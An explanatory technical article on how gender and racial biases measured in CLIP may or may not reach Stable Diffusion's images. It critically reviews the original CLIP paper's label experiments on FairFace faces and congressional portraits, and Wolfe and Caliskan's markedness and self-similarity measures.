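# How Bias in CLIP's Text Encoder Reaches Diffusion Image Generators, and What the Evidence on Women's Appearance Shows

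## CLIP and its place in an image generator

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network, the text encoder, turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The other, the image encoder, does the same for a picture. OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Developers of image generators later built the text encoder into their own systems, most prominently Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models that produce pictures from written prompts.

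Researchers have measured social biases both in CLIP and in the pictures that Stable Diffusion produces, and papers on image generation often link the two causally. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, write that biases in CLIP "can propagate into the generated images", including its tendency to direct more attention to women's physical features, such as hair. An appendix to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) makes the stronger claim that such biases "are shown to propagate" into image generation. How far anyone has shown this depends in part on which piece of CLIP a generator contains and what that piece does.

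### How CLIP learns, and how it scores a picture

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. For variety, they searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries (roughly, every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, plus some additions) and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP's only supervision is the text that already accompanied each image on the web.

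Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. The two encoders produce a vector, or embedding, for every image and every text in the batch, and the training procedure compares each image with each text. It then adjusts both networks so that the 32,768 true pairs score higher and the billion or so mismatched pairings score lower. The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

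$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a caption's vector and a picture's vector equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can lower its training error by learning any pattern that helps match captions with pictures, including social patterns. If captions containing "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, a text vector for "nurse" that is close to the vectors for pictures of women will, on average, produce a lower error than one that is not.

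The same machinery can label pictures with no training for the task, which is what Radford and colleagues mean by zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a nurse", embeds the sentences and the picture, and takes the label with the highest cosine similarity. Suppose the picture shows someone in hospital scrubs, the labels are "nurse", "doctor" and "teacher", and the similarities come out at 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented numbers). CLIP multiplies them by a scale factor, which it learns in training and which Radford and colleagues cap at 100, and converts the results into probabilities:

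$$p_i=\frac{e^{100\,c_i}}{\sum_j e^{100\,c_j}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the similarity for label $i$. "Nurse" gets 88%, "doctor" 12% and "teacher" less than 0.1%, so a gap of 0.02 in cosine similarity produces a large difference in probability. If "nurse" is removed from the list, "doctor" gets 99%, even though the photograph and its vector have not changed. CLIP can only choose among the labels it is given, so a bias test that uses zero-shot classification depends on the tester's list of labels as well as on the model.

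The method works well enough to have become a standard tool. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training examples.

### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and have a network predict that noise. To make a new picture they start from pure noise and let the network remove it step by step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cut the cost by doing this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network expands to full size at the end. When captions guide the process, training minimises

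$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\|^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $z_t$ the noisy compressed picture at step $t$, $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. This network is the noise prediction network.

*What the DAAM* (2022) outlines how the generator starts with random noise as the compressed picture, passes the prompt through the text encoder, removes noise repeatedly, then decodes the result. At each noise-removal step, the prompt's vectors enter the noise prediction network through an operation called cross-attention. The prompt's wording can affect the picture only through these vectors.

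This design does not require CLIP, and Rombach and colleagues trained their own text encoder jointly with the noise prediction network. The released Stable Diffusion, however, uses a "fixed, pretrained text encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14)", according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*. Training Stable Diffusion did not change this encoder, so any bias in its vectors comes from CLIP's own training. The noise prediction network can add bias of its own, because it learned what a nurse looks like from different data, the English part of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images.

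The encoder also varies between versions. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, as the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2. According to LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14*, that encoder was trained on English data from LAION-5B, so a bias measured in OpenAI's CLIP may differ in size in OpenCLIP. Developers have since moved away from CLIP. *FullFlow* (2026) describes the mixed encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) presents Qwen-Image as part of a trend towards using language models as the encoder. FLUX.2-klein also has no CLIP encoder (*ImageTTS*, 2026).

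| Generator | Text encoder | Role of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L | sole encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | sole encoder |
| SDXL | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | both encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL (a text-only language model) and CLIP | shared with T5 |
| FLUX.1 | T5, plus one summary vector from CLIP | secondary |
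| Qwen-Image | Qwen language model | none |
| FLUX.2-klein | Qwen3 language model | none |

### Tests on photographs, generators that use text

Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder to generate an image from a prompt. Most published tests of CLIP's bias, however, embed photographs, which requires CLIP's image encoder.

*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical measure of bias, MaxSkew@k. The tester chooses a description that doesn't mention gender or race, such as "a smart person", and retrieves from a collection of face photographs the $k$ faces whose vectors are closest to the description's. For each group, the tester divides the group's share of those $k$ faces by its share of the whole collection and takes the logarithm. MaxSkew@k is the largest result. If men make up half the collection and three quarters of the top 1,000, the skew is $\ln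 1.5$, or about 0.41. The measure does not separate skew that comes from the text vector for "a smart person" from skew that comes from how the image encoder arranges men's and women's faces, but only the text vector would reach Stable Diffusion.

An appendix to *Fair Diffusion* (2023) names CLIP as a source of the shift in bias between LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion. It bases this on CLIP's similarity scores between images of people and images of other concepts, such as engineering and caregiving. CLIP may be a source of the shift, but these scores come from its image encoder, which Stable Diffusion lacks, so they do not test the text encoder.

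The halves are not strangers to each other, of course. Training pulled them together, and a lean that shows up in photographs probably has some counterpart on the text side. It is also easy enough to check directly. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, work with prompts alone. They take a base prompt $b$ such as "nurse" and an attribute $a$ such as "woman", write $e$ for the text encoder, and call the embedding of $b$ $\varepsilon$-close to $a$ if

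$$\|e(a+b)-e(b)\|\le\varepsilon$$

An encoder leans female on "nurse", in this sense, if "nurse" lies closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse".

### Encoder bias, output bias and propagation

Encoder bias is a difference between social groups in CLIP's embeddings or in the labels CLIP assigns. Output bias is a difference between social groups in the generated pictures. Propagation is the claim that encoder bias causes part of the output bias.

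The literature does not always distinguish these. Ramos and colleagues define "bias transfer" causally, as a pretrained model's biases inducing biases in a model built from it. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) describe a directional flow of bias in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, but they measure a correlation. They scored how strongly images or texts associate social groups with pleasant or unpleasant content, then looked at what the model retrieved for the same items. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 over 114 analyses. They acknowledge that this does not fully establish causality. Retrieval also ranks items by the same similarities used in the bias score, so some agreement is almost guaranteed.

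The pattern was much weaker when there was further training between CLIP and the output. Ramos and colleagues trained systems on top of 29 CLIP models to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and found no consistent trend across 28 correlation analyses. Neither team generated images, so neither result settles whether CLIP's bias reaches the images made by Stable Diffusion, which also has a separately trained network between the encoder and the output.

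Output bias takes two forms, which the survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024) calls context-to-gender and gender-to-context. Context-to-gender bias means that a neutral prompt ("a photo of a nurse") does not yield women and men equally often. Gender-to-context bias means that prompts which name a gender yield pictures that differ in other ways. In *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (2023), Mannering gave Stable Diffusion paired prompts about men and women with unspecified objects, and an object detector found 38 ties in the male pictures and 5 in the female ones. The claim about women's physical features concerns gender-to-context bias, because it is about what pictures of women emphasise. Most of the numbers in the literature, however, describe context-to-gender bias, or how many women appear.

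### How researchers count gender in pictures

The usual procedure is to generate many pictures from a neutral prompt, have a classifier label the perceived gender of the person in each, and report the share of each gender. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used 62 occupations, four prompts per occupation and 500 pictures per prompt, for a total of 124,000 pictures for one model. They kept pictures with a single detectable face and a predicted gender probability of at least 0.9, then computed the percentage of women. They defined bias as the distance between that percentage and 50%.

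Others report a skew score. Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions and used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to judge whether the person looked male or female. They then took the share of the more common gender in each profession and averaged those shares. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 85.18%. A generator that chose each person's gender at random with equal odds would still score about 62%, because ten random choices seldom split evenly. The score also doesn't show which gender was more common, so ten male plumbers and ten female plumbers would score the same.

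The classifier can be biased too, and it is often CLIP. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies that label people this way. Seshadri and colleagues also did so, noting that Stable Diffusion shares CLIP's text encoder. In *Generated Bias* (2024), Mandal, Leavy and Little embed both prompts and pictures with CLIP and argue that this adds no outside bias, since the generators they test already contain CLIP. But Stable Diffusion does not contain CLIP's image encoder, so any bias in that encoder would appear in the results as a bias of the pictures. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) takes more precautions. It uses a multimodal language model to classify a crop of each person, so that a kitchen or workshop in the background cannot affect the label, and a check against human labels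 found near-perfect accuracy.

Nearly all of these studies sort people into women and men. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, six went beyond these two categories. Sorting generated figures this way is less objectionable than sorting photographs of real people, because a generated figure has no gender identity to get wrong, but the classifier still relies on appearance alone. The resulting counts exclude anyone outside the two categories.

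### What would show that the encoder is a cause

If a text encoder had no gender lean on "nurse" but the noise prediction network attached to it had learned from pictures in which most nurses were women, the generator would very likely draw women. It would also draw women if the training pictures were balanced but the encoder gave "nurse" almost the same vector as "woman nurse". Counting the women in the generated pictures therefore doesn't show whether the bias came from the encoder or the network.

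Finding that the encoder and the pictures lean the same way, occupation by occupation, is also weak evidence that the encoder causes the bias in the pictures. CLIP and Stable Diffusion both learned from captioned web images, and this common origin would produce the agreement even if the encoder's lean had no effect on the pictures. Kuchlous and colleagues found such agreement in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and acknowledged that the imbalanced training data could equally explain it. The source of the bias is still disputed. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites some work that finds the bias in the text embeddings and other work that finds it inside the noise prediction network.

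Testing whether the text encoder causes bias in the images requires changing part of the system. *LightFair* (2025) alters the text encoder, leaves the rest of the generator alone and measures the output again. However, an altered encoder may reduce bias by offsetting an imbalance that the noise prediction network learned from its own data, just as typing "male nurse" produces more male nurses whatever the source of the original imbalance. Kuchlous and colleagues instead train a diffusion model from scratch on balanced images with deliberately biased prompt embeddings. Any bias in that model's output must come from the embeddings, though its size is a poor guide to the size of the bias in Stable Diffusion. If generators without CLIP show the same imbalance after training on similar images, CLIP is not necessary for it. Both the encoder and the noise prediction network may well contribute,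 so the quantity to estimate is how much of the output bias would disappear if the encoder were neutral and everything else stayed the same.

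## What the original CLIP paper found about labels for men and women

The claim that CLIP directs more attention to women's physical features goes back to the paper that introduced CLIP. Near the end of that paper, Radford and colleagues describe giving CLIP photographs of people and recording which labels it chose for men and for women. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reported the same experiments later that year, with the same figures and much of the same wording. Five of its six authors had worked on the first paper, so the two papers count as a single piece of evidence.

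The follow-up does name the model, ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1 uses. The experiments, however, depend on its image encoder as well.

### Crime labels on 10,000 faces

One experiment used FairFace, a collection of face photographs designed to be balanced across ages, two genders and seven racial categories. CLIP had to choose one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 faces. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender. Radford and colleagues added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). Every face had a correct label among the fourteen, so choosing any of the seven added labels was an error.

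CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces. It gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all faces. That rate was about 14% for the faces of Black people and no more than 8% for any other racial group.

The crime labels followed a different racial pattern. White faces received them most often (24.9%), ahead of Indian (24.4%), Middle Eastern (19.7%) and Black faces (16.4%), while East Asian faces rarely did (1.3%). A likely reason is that CLIP is bad at recognising White people as White. In a separate test, it identified race correctly for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of the others, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is White. If "White man" is a weak match for a photograph of a White man, a wrong label can beat it with a lower similarity score. The rate of crime labels therefore depends on how well the correct label matches the face, as well as on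 how well "criminal" does.

The list of labels strongly affected the results for children. With the original list, CLIP gave 35.0% of faces aged 3 to 9 a crime or non-human label. When Radford and colleagues added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. It fell from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19, but only from 16.3% to 15.0% for people in their twenties. They call the choice of labels "class design". They report the effect of the new label only by age, so it is unclear how much of the gap between men and women would remain with a different list.

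### The study behind the Congress experiment

The finding about hair comes from another experiment, which copies the design of a study by social scientists. In that study, *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a few labels for any picture. Lockhart (2020), a member of the team, writes in *Gender bias in image labeling systems* that they had set out to study the pictures politicians tweet and then began to doubt the labelling tools.

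They tested the tools on the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress. These portraits are very uniform. Each shows one person in business clothes looking at the camera, usually in front of a plain background, and everyone pictured has the same job.

Schwemmer and colleagues point out that a labelling service can be accurate and biased at once. A picture has many true labels and the service returns only a few, so it can mention brown hair for women and leave it out for brown-haired men without ever making a mistake. Their standard for an unbiased service is that, among pictures that do contain a feature, the label is equally likely for both genders:

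$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{feature},\text{woman})=P(\text{label}\mid\text{feature},\text{man})$$

The authors sorted all the labels from Google's service into categories and adjusted for age, race and party. Women's portraits received an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits and the body, against 1.8 for men's. Men's portraits received more labels about occupation (4.7 against 3) and clothing. "Hairstyle" appeared on more than half of the women's portraits and on very few of the men's. The authors then counted by hand how many people had a full head of visible hair and found that women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have one, so a difference in who had hair could not explain the difference in labels.

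Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed similar patterns. Microsoft's also made plain errors, such as "cake" and "kitchen" on portraits of congresswomen that contained neither.

### What CLIP did with the portraits

Radford and colleagues first checked whether CLIP could tell the congressmen from the congresswomen, and it got every portrait right. They then gave it two lists of labels, one of 300 occupations and one combining all the labels that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services had returned for the portraits.

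The researchers kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, first 4% and then 0.5%, rather than only the most probable label. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP was not designed for this use, but argue that the lower-ranked labels can still show signs of bias.

With the occupation list and the 4% threshold, the top labels for both genders included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At the 0.5% threshold, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

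With the combined list, CLIP produced the result that later papers cite: it attached labels about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair", "blonde" and "blond", to women more often than to men. It attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, and only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, the labels typical of men also shifted to appearance, with words such as "suit", "tie" and "necktie". CLIP still rarely used its descriptive words for women to describe men.

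### How a threshold decides which labels appear

CLIP's probabilities for a portrait add up to 100% across the whole list of labels, so at most 25 labels can reach 4%, and at most 200 can reach 0.5%. With a scale factor of 100, the two thresholds differ by only $\ln 8/100$, or about 0.02, in cosine similarity.

The invented probabilities below show how this could produce the change in the men's labels. No single label in the last row reaches 0.5%.

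| Label | A congressman's portrait | A congresswoman's portrait |
|---|---|---|
| official | 60% | 60% |
| executive | 30% | 2% |
| brown hair | 0.3% | 30% |
| suit | 3% | 0.4% |
| tie | 2% | 0.1% |
| all other labels together | 4.7% | 7.5% |

At the 4% threshold, the man's portrait gets the labels "official" and "executive", and the woman's gets "official" and "brown hair". The label that differs seems to describe his profession but her appearance. At 0.5%, the woman's portrait also gets "executive" and the man's also gets "suit" and "tie", so the labels that only he has are about his clothes. "Brown hair" still appears only for the woman, even if his hair is brown too.

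Radford and colleagues suggest the same explanation. At the 4% threshold, CLIP did not use "executive" and "military person" for women. At 0.5% it used them for both genders, which left clothing labels as more distinctive of men. So the contrast between men's professions and women's looks depends partly on the threshold. The finding that CLIP rarely gave men the descriptive labels it gave women is firmer, because it appeared at both thresholds.

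The man's labels also depend on which other labels are in the list. Without "executive", "suit" would rise from 3% to 4.3% and pass the higher threshold of 4%, so he would be labeled "suit" at both thresholds. Including near-synonyms can keep a label below the threshold. The combined list contained both "tie" and "necktie", and if CLIP splits 6% evenly between them, neither reaches 4%.

### Picking the most gendered labels

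The chart that goes with this experiment shows the 20 most gendered labels for women and the 20 for men, at the 0.5% threshold. Radford and colleagues picked them with chi-squared tests, as Schwemmer and colleagues had done. The test compares the number of portraits that received a label, $O$, with the number to expect if gender made no difference, $E$:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The sum runs over four groups, which are women with the label, women without it, men with it and men without it. Suppose there are 100 portraits of women and 400 of men, and "blonde" appears on 40 of each. That is 16% of all portraits, so if the label were equally common among women and men, it would appear on 16 women and 64 men. The score comes to about 54. A label that appears on 4 women and 4 men is also four times as common among women, but it scores under 5. Labels therefore score highest when they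 are common overall and much more common for one gender.

Such a chart is useful for finding differences but not for judging their overall size, because it leaves out every label that CLIP used equally for both genders. It also can't show whether words about appearance make up a larger share of all the labels given to women than of those given to men. For Google's service, the count of 5.3 against 1.8 shows this. Neither CLIP paper reports an equivalent count, so no single number supports the claim that "CLIP attends more to women's physical features."

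### Real differences between the portraits

Some of the gendered labels are correct. None of the congresswomen in the portraits that Schwemmer and colleagues used wore a necktie, so even a perfect labeller would give "tie" only to men.

Hair colour is harder to judge. If a larger share of the women had blonde or brown hair, because more of the men were grey or bald or because more of the women dyed their hair, an accurate labeller would use those words more often for women. The hand count recorded whether hair was visible but not its colour, so it can help show bias in Google's use of "hairstyle", which suits anyone with hair, but not in CLIP's use of "blonde". A better test would compare how often CLIP gives the label "brown hair" to brown-haired men and to brown-haired women. Until someone does this, the hair labels are only suggestive evidence of bias in CLIP.

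Uniform portraits avoid a problem with tests on everyday photographs, where men and women tend to appear in different surroundings. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that used only the objects in a picture to guess a person's gender, and it was right 71% to 81% of the time across four collections. When they blacked out a tenth of the objects, the gender skew they measured in CLIP ViT-L/14 changed by 9% to 18%. Lightly blurring the background changed it by 11% to 24%. Plain backgrounds remove most of the effect of surroundings, but hair and clothes are still visible.

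### Labels from other companies

Another complication is that the combined list took its vocabulary from biased services. Schwemmer and colleagues note that "bald" and "short hair" were missing from the labels Google returned. CLIP could label a congresswoman blonde, but it could not have labeled a congressman bald unless Amazon or Microsoft supplied that label.

CLIP matched words to pictures using its own similarity scores and never received the other services' labels for particular portraits, so its result is not a copy of Google's. But a list with more words for women's looks than for men's gives even an unbiased model more chances to describe women by their looks. A fairer test would use a list with as many appearance words for men as for women. The occupation list can't provide this test because it has no appearance words.

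Radford and colleagues write that "these experiments are not comprehensive" and present them as illustrations meant to prompt further work. They found a difference in the labels CLIP gave to men and women in one set of official portraits. The test does not examine the text vector for "woman". A photograph of a woman can score high on "brown hair" even if that vector contains little about hair.

### Later audits

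Later audits cover many more words and models, but mostly concern crime, occupation and character. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing appearance in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They compiled 374 words in categories that include appearance, put each into a caption and retrieved the 100 FairFace photographs closest to that caption. They used normalised entropy to score how evenly the results split by gender. An even split scores 1, a set of 100 men scores 0, and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

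Across four CLIP models, occupation, not appearance, was by far the most lopsided category. The score does not record direction, so an appearance word that retrieves only men counts the same as one that retrieves only women. For OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the model that supplies Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder, Hamidieh and colleagues also report which words lean toward men and which toward women. They take a caption's average similarity to one gender's faces, subtract its average similarity to the other's, and divide by the standard deviation over all faces. The appearance word closest to men was "handsome", at 1.19, and the one closest to women was "pretty", at 0.68. These scores are not very surprising, since English speakers already use "handsome" mainly for men and "pretty" mainly for women. They give no sign that the model ties appearance more closely to women. The photographs show only faces,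 so they provide little evidence about clothes.

Other audits examine what makes a CLIP model more or less biased. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP at two model sizes. The table gives the gender gap in its crime test on FairFace and on PATA, a collection of images of people in scenes such as offices. A score of 1 means that one gender was given the crime labels twice as often as the other.

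| Model | Training pairs | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 400 million, OpenAI | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| CLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | 400 million, OpenAI | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million, LAION | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion, LAION | 1.07 | 1.98 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million, LAION | 2.18 | 3.10 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion, LAION | 2.65 | 1.24 |

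In OpenAI's CLIP, the larger model had a smaller gap, while in OpenCLIP the larger model usually had a bigger one. More LAION data widened the gap in three of four comparisons. The abstract says LAION data improved gender fairness, but when model size and data size were equal, the LAION models had the wider gap in three of the four cases here.

These ratios can mislead when a label is rare. On FairFace, the large OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs gave crime labels to about 3% of faces, and OpenAI's large model gave them to about 13%. If the numbers of men and women are equal, OpenCLIP's score of 2.65 means it labeled roughly 4.7% of men and 1.3% of women this way, and OpenAI's score of 0.23 means roughly 14.3% of men and 11.7% of women. The two gaps are similar in percentage points. The score also depends on the design of the test. The original CLIP paper's rates of 16.5% for men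 and 9.8% for women would score 0.68, about three times the 0.23 that Al Sahili and colleagues found for the same ViT-L/14 architecture with a different procedure.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a study of racial bias, also found more bias with more training data. A model trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs gave "criminal" as the top label for 21.2% of Black women's faces, and one trained on 2 billion pairs did so for 41.3%.

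Occupational stereotypes persist in newer systems that find things in a picture from a written description. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) reports that SAM 3, one such system, picked a woman 46.1 percentage points more often for stereotypically female occupations than for stereotypically male ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, the difference was 40.7 points.

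## What Wolfe and Caliskan measured, and what "attention" means in their work

Radford and colleagues counted labels. The word "attention" comes from two later studies by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) examined which people CLIP tends to describe by gender, age or race. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) examined which race labels CLIP gives to faces that blend two people.

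In the markedness study, "attention" is an interpretation of how closely CLIP groups photographs of women together. In the hypodescent study, it paraphrases the label counts in the original CLIP paper. Neither study measured how strongly CLIP responds to women's hair or bodies.

### Which photographs get a gender label

Linguists call a word "marked" when it carries an extra sign that its counterpart lacks. "Lioness" is marked, while the unmarked "lion" can also stand for the whole species. People do something similar with social groups when they write "a female surgeon" for a woman and just "a surgeon" for a man.

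Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP had picked up this habit from its captions. They used the 86,744 training photographs in FairFace, a face dataset that Radford and colleagues also used. Crowd workers had sorted the faces into two genders, seven racial groups and nine age bands, so "women" here means people the workers perceived as female.

Wolfe and Caliskan compared each photograph's embedding with the embeddings of "a photo of a person", "a photo of a male person" and "a photo of a female person". If "a photo of a person" had the highest cosine similarity, they counted the photograph as unmarked. Otherwise they counted it as marked, even if CLIP had picked the wrong gender. They ran the same test with the race and age labels.

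The neutral sentence came first for 15.2% of women and 26.7% of men. The difference by race was larger. The neutral sentence came first for 47.9% of White people and less than 17% of people in every other group. It also came first for more than half of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten.

The test records only which sentence ranks first, so a photograph with a similarity of 0.251 to "a female person" and 0.250 to "a person" counts as marked, just like one with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25. The wording of the sentences probably matters too, since people seldom write "female person" in a caption. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that other prompts might change the results. The percentages for gender, race and age are not comparable, because the neutral sentence is ranked against two others in the gender test, seven in the race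 test and nine in the age test.

This half of the study is more relevant to image generation because the sentences go through CLIP's text encoder. But the ranking depends just as much on the photographs' embeddings, so it does not isolate that encoder. Wolfe and Caliskan tested ViT-B/32, which accounted for more than 98% of CLIP downloads from a popular software library at the time, whereas Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder of a larger model, ViT-L/14.

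### How self-similarity works

Wolfe and Caliskan also compared the photographs with one another, without any sentences. They define the self-similarity of a group $G$ of $n$ photographs as the mean cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$s(G)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of photograph $i$. The sum counts each pair twice, and so does the divisor.

Suppose three photographs have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two of them is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. The three pairs give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and the self-similarity is their mean, about 0.79. If we replace (0.6, 0.8) with (0.96, 0.28), the pairs give 0.8, 0.96 and 0.94, and the self-similarity rises to 0.90. The higher score means that the new set of embeddings is more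 alike, but we can't tell from it what the photographs have in common.

For FairFace, self-similarity was 0.592 for women and 0.566 for men. As angles, these are about 53.7 and 55.5 degrees, so the difference is modest.

FairFace contains more men than women, so Wolfe and Caliskan removed men at random until the numbers matched, calculated the scores, repeated this 10,000 times and reported the mean. This makes the groups equal in size but hardly affects the scores, because self-similarity is an average over pairs and every pair of men is equally likely to be kept. It also leaves the mix of ages and races within each gender unchanged. If the women in FairFace were concentrated in fewer age bands than the men, that alone would make the women look more alike.

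Comparing women and men of the same age partly addresses this problem. The gap first appears among people in their twenties and widens with each older age band.

| Age | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 0.619 | 0.583 | 0.036 |
| 50–59 | 0.635 | 0.584 | 0.051 |
| 60–69 | 0.651 | 0.586 | 0.065 |
| Over 70 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.071 |

Self-similarity also differed by race, from 0.573 for White people to 0.626 for Indian people. Wolfe and Caliskan then split the photographs into 126 groups by gender, age and race together. The ten least self-similar groups were all male, and six were White. The ten most self-similar groups were all children under ten or people over 70, and six were female. Among people over 70, Black women scored 0.712 and White men 0.613. That gap of 0.099 is larger than the gap at that age between women and men, or between any two racial groups.

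Narrow groups score higher on self-similarity than broad ones because their members have more in common. The least self-similar of the 126 narrow groups, White men in their fifties, scored 0.593, slightly above the figure for women as a whole. Scores are therefore comparable only between equally broad groups.

The labels showed a similar combined effect of race and gender, with one exception. White men got a race label less often than Black women at every age, and an age label less often at nearly every age. But from age 50, Black women got a gender label less often than White men.

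### Does clustering show attention to gender?

Wolfe and Caliskan take the higher score for women as a sign that CLIP "directs more attention to gender in forming representations of women". They reason that if CLIP encodes a trait strongly for a group, that group's embeddings will share that component and lie closer together. They cite earlier work that found single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept in many forms, such as a drawing of Spider-Man, the written word "spider" and a person in the costume. If embeddings encode concepts in this way, a tight cluster may reflect a shared concept, such as "woman", rather than a superficial likeness between pictures.

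That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the score does not measure it. When $n$ embeddings of length 1 have the average $m$, their self-similarity is

$$s(G)=\frac{n\|m\|^2-1}{n-1}\approx\|m\|^2$$

where the approximation holds for large groups. The more the embeddings differ, the more they cancel out in the average and the shorter $m$ becomes. Self-similarity thus measures how little a group varies, in every respect that CLIP encodes.

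Now let $c$ be the midpoint between the average embedding of women and the average embedding of men, and let $d$ be the first average minus the second. The two scores are then

$$s_{\text{women}}\approx\|c\|^2+\tfrac14\|d\|^2+c\cdot d$$

$$s_{\text{men}}\approx\|c\|^2+\tfrac14\|d\|^2-c\cdot d$$

The length of $d$ is the distance in CLIP between the average woman and the average man. It adds the same amount to both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves $2\,c\cdot d$. CLIP could therefore separate the genders sharply and still give them equal self-similarity. It could also produce the observed gap of 0.026 with averages only about 0.02 apart, compared with about 0.9 for two randomly chosen photographs.

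Interpreting the gap as "attention to gender" requires assuming that photographs of men lie near a neutral "person" and photographs of women lie away from it in a common direction. Women's embeddings would then share a "female" component with no male counterpart. This geometric version of markedness may be right, and the label test gives it some support.

However, the two measures diverge when Wolfe and Caliskan break them down by age. If self-similarity reflected attention to gender, the gap in self-similarity between women and men should be widest at the ages where CLIP's use of gender labels differs most. The labels differ most in childhood. CLIP gave a gender label to 61.9% of girls and 41.0% of boys aged 3 to 9, and to 86.7% of girls and 68.9% of boys aged 10 to 19, but the gap in self-similarity is not yet visible at those ages. Among people in their fifties and sixties, the difference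 in labels shrinks while the gap in self-similarity grows. CLIP gave a gender label to 91.5% of women in their thirties but only 60.8% of women over 70, although the older women's photographs are far more alike.

Age is a more likely explanation for the similarity among older women's embeddings. CLIP gave an age label to 74.7% of women in their fifties, compared with 52.6% of men. The most self-similar group was Black boys aged 0 to 2, at 0.767. CLIP seldom gives a gender label to children that young, so their photographs presumably cluster because they show toddlers.

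### Other explanations for the clustering

The photographs of women may be more uniform than those of men. If most of the women have long hair, while the men variously have beards, moustaches, shaved heads and full hair, any model that registers hair will place the women closer together. This would happen even if the model weighted hair equally for both genders. Makeup, pose and smiling could have the same effect.

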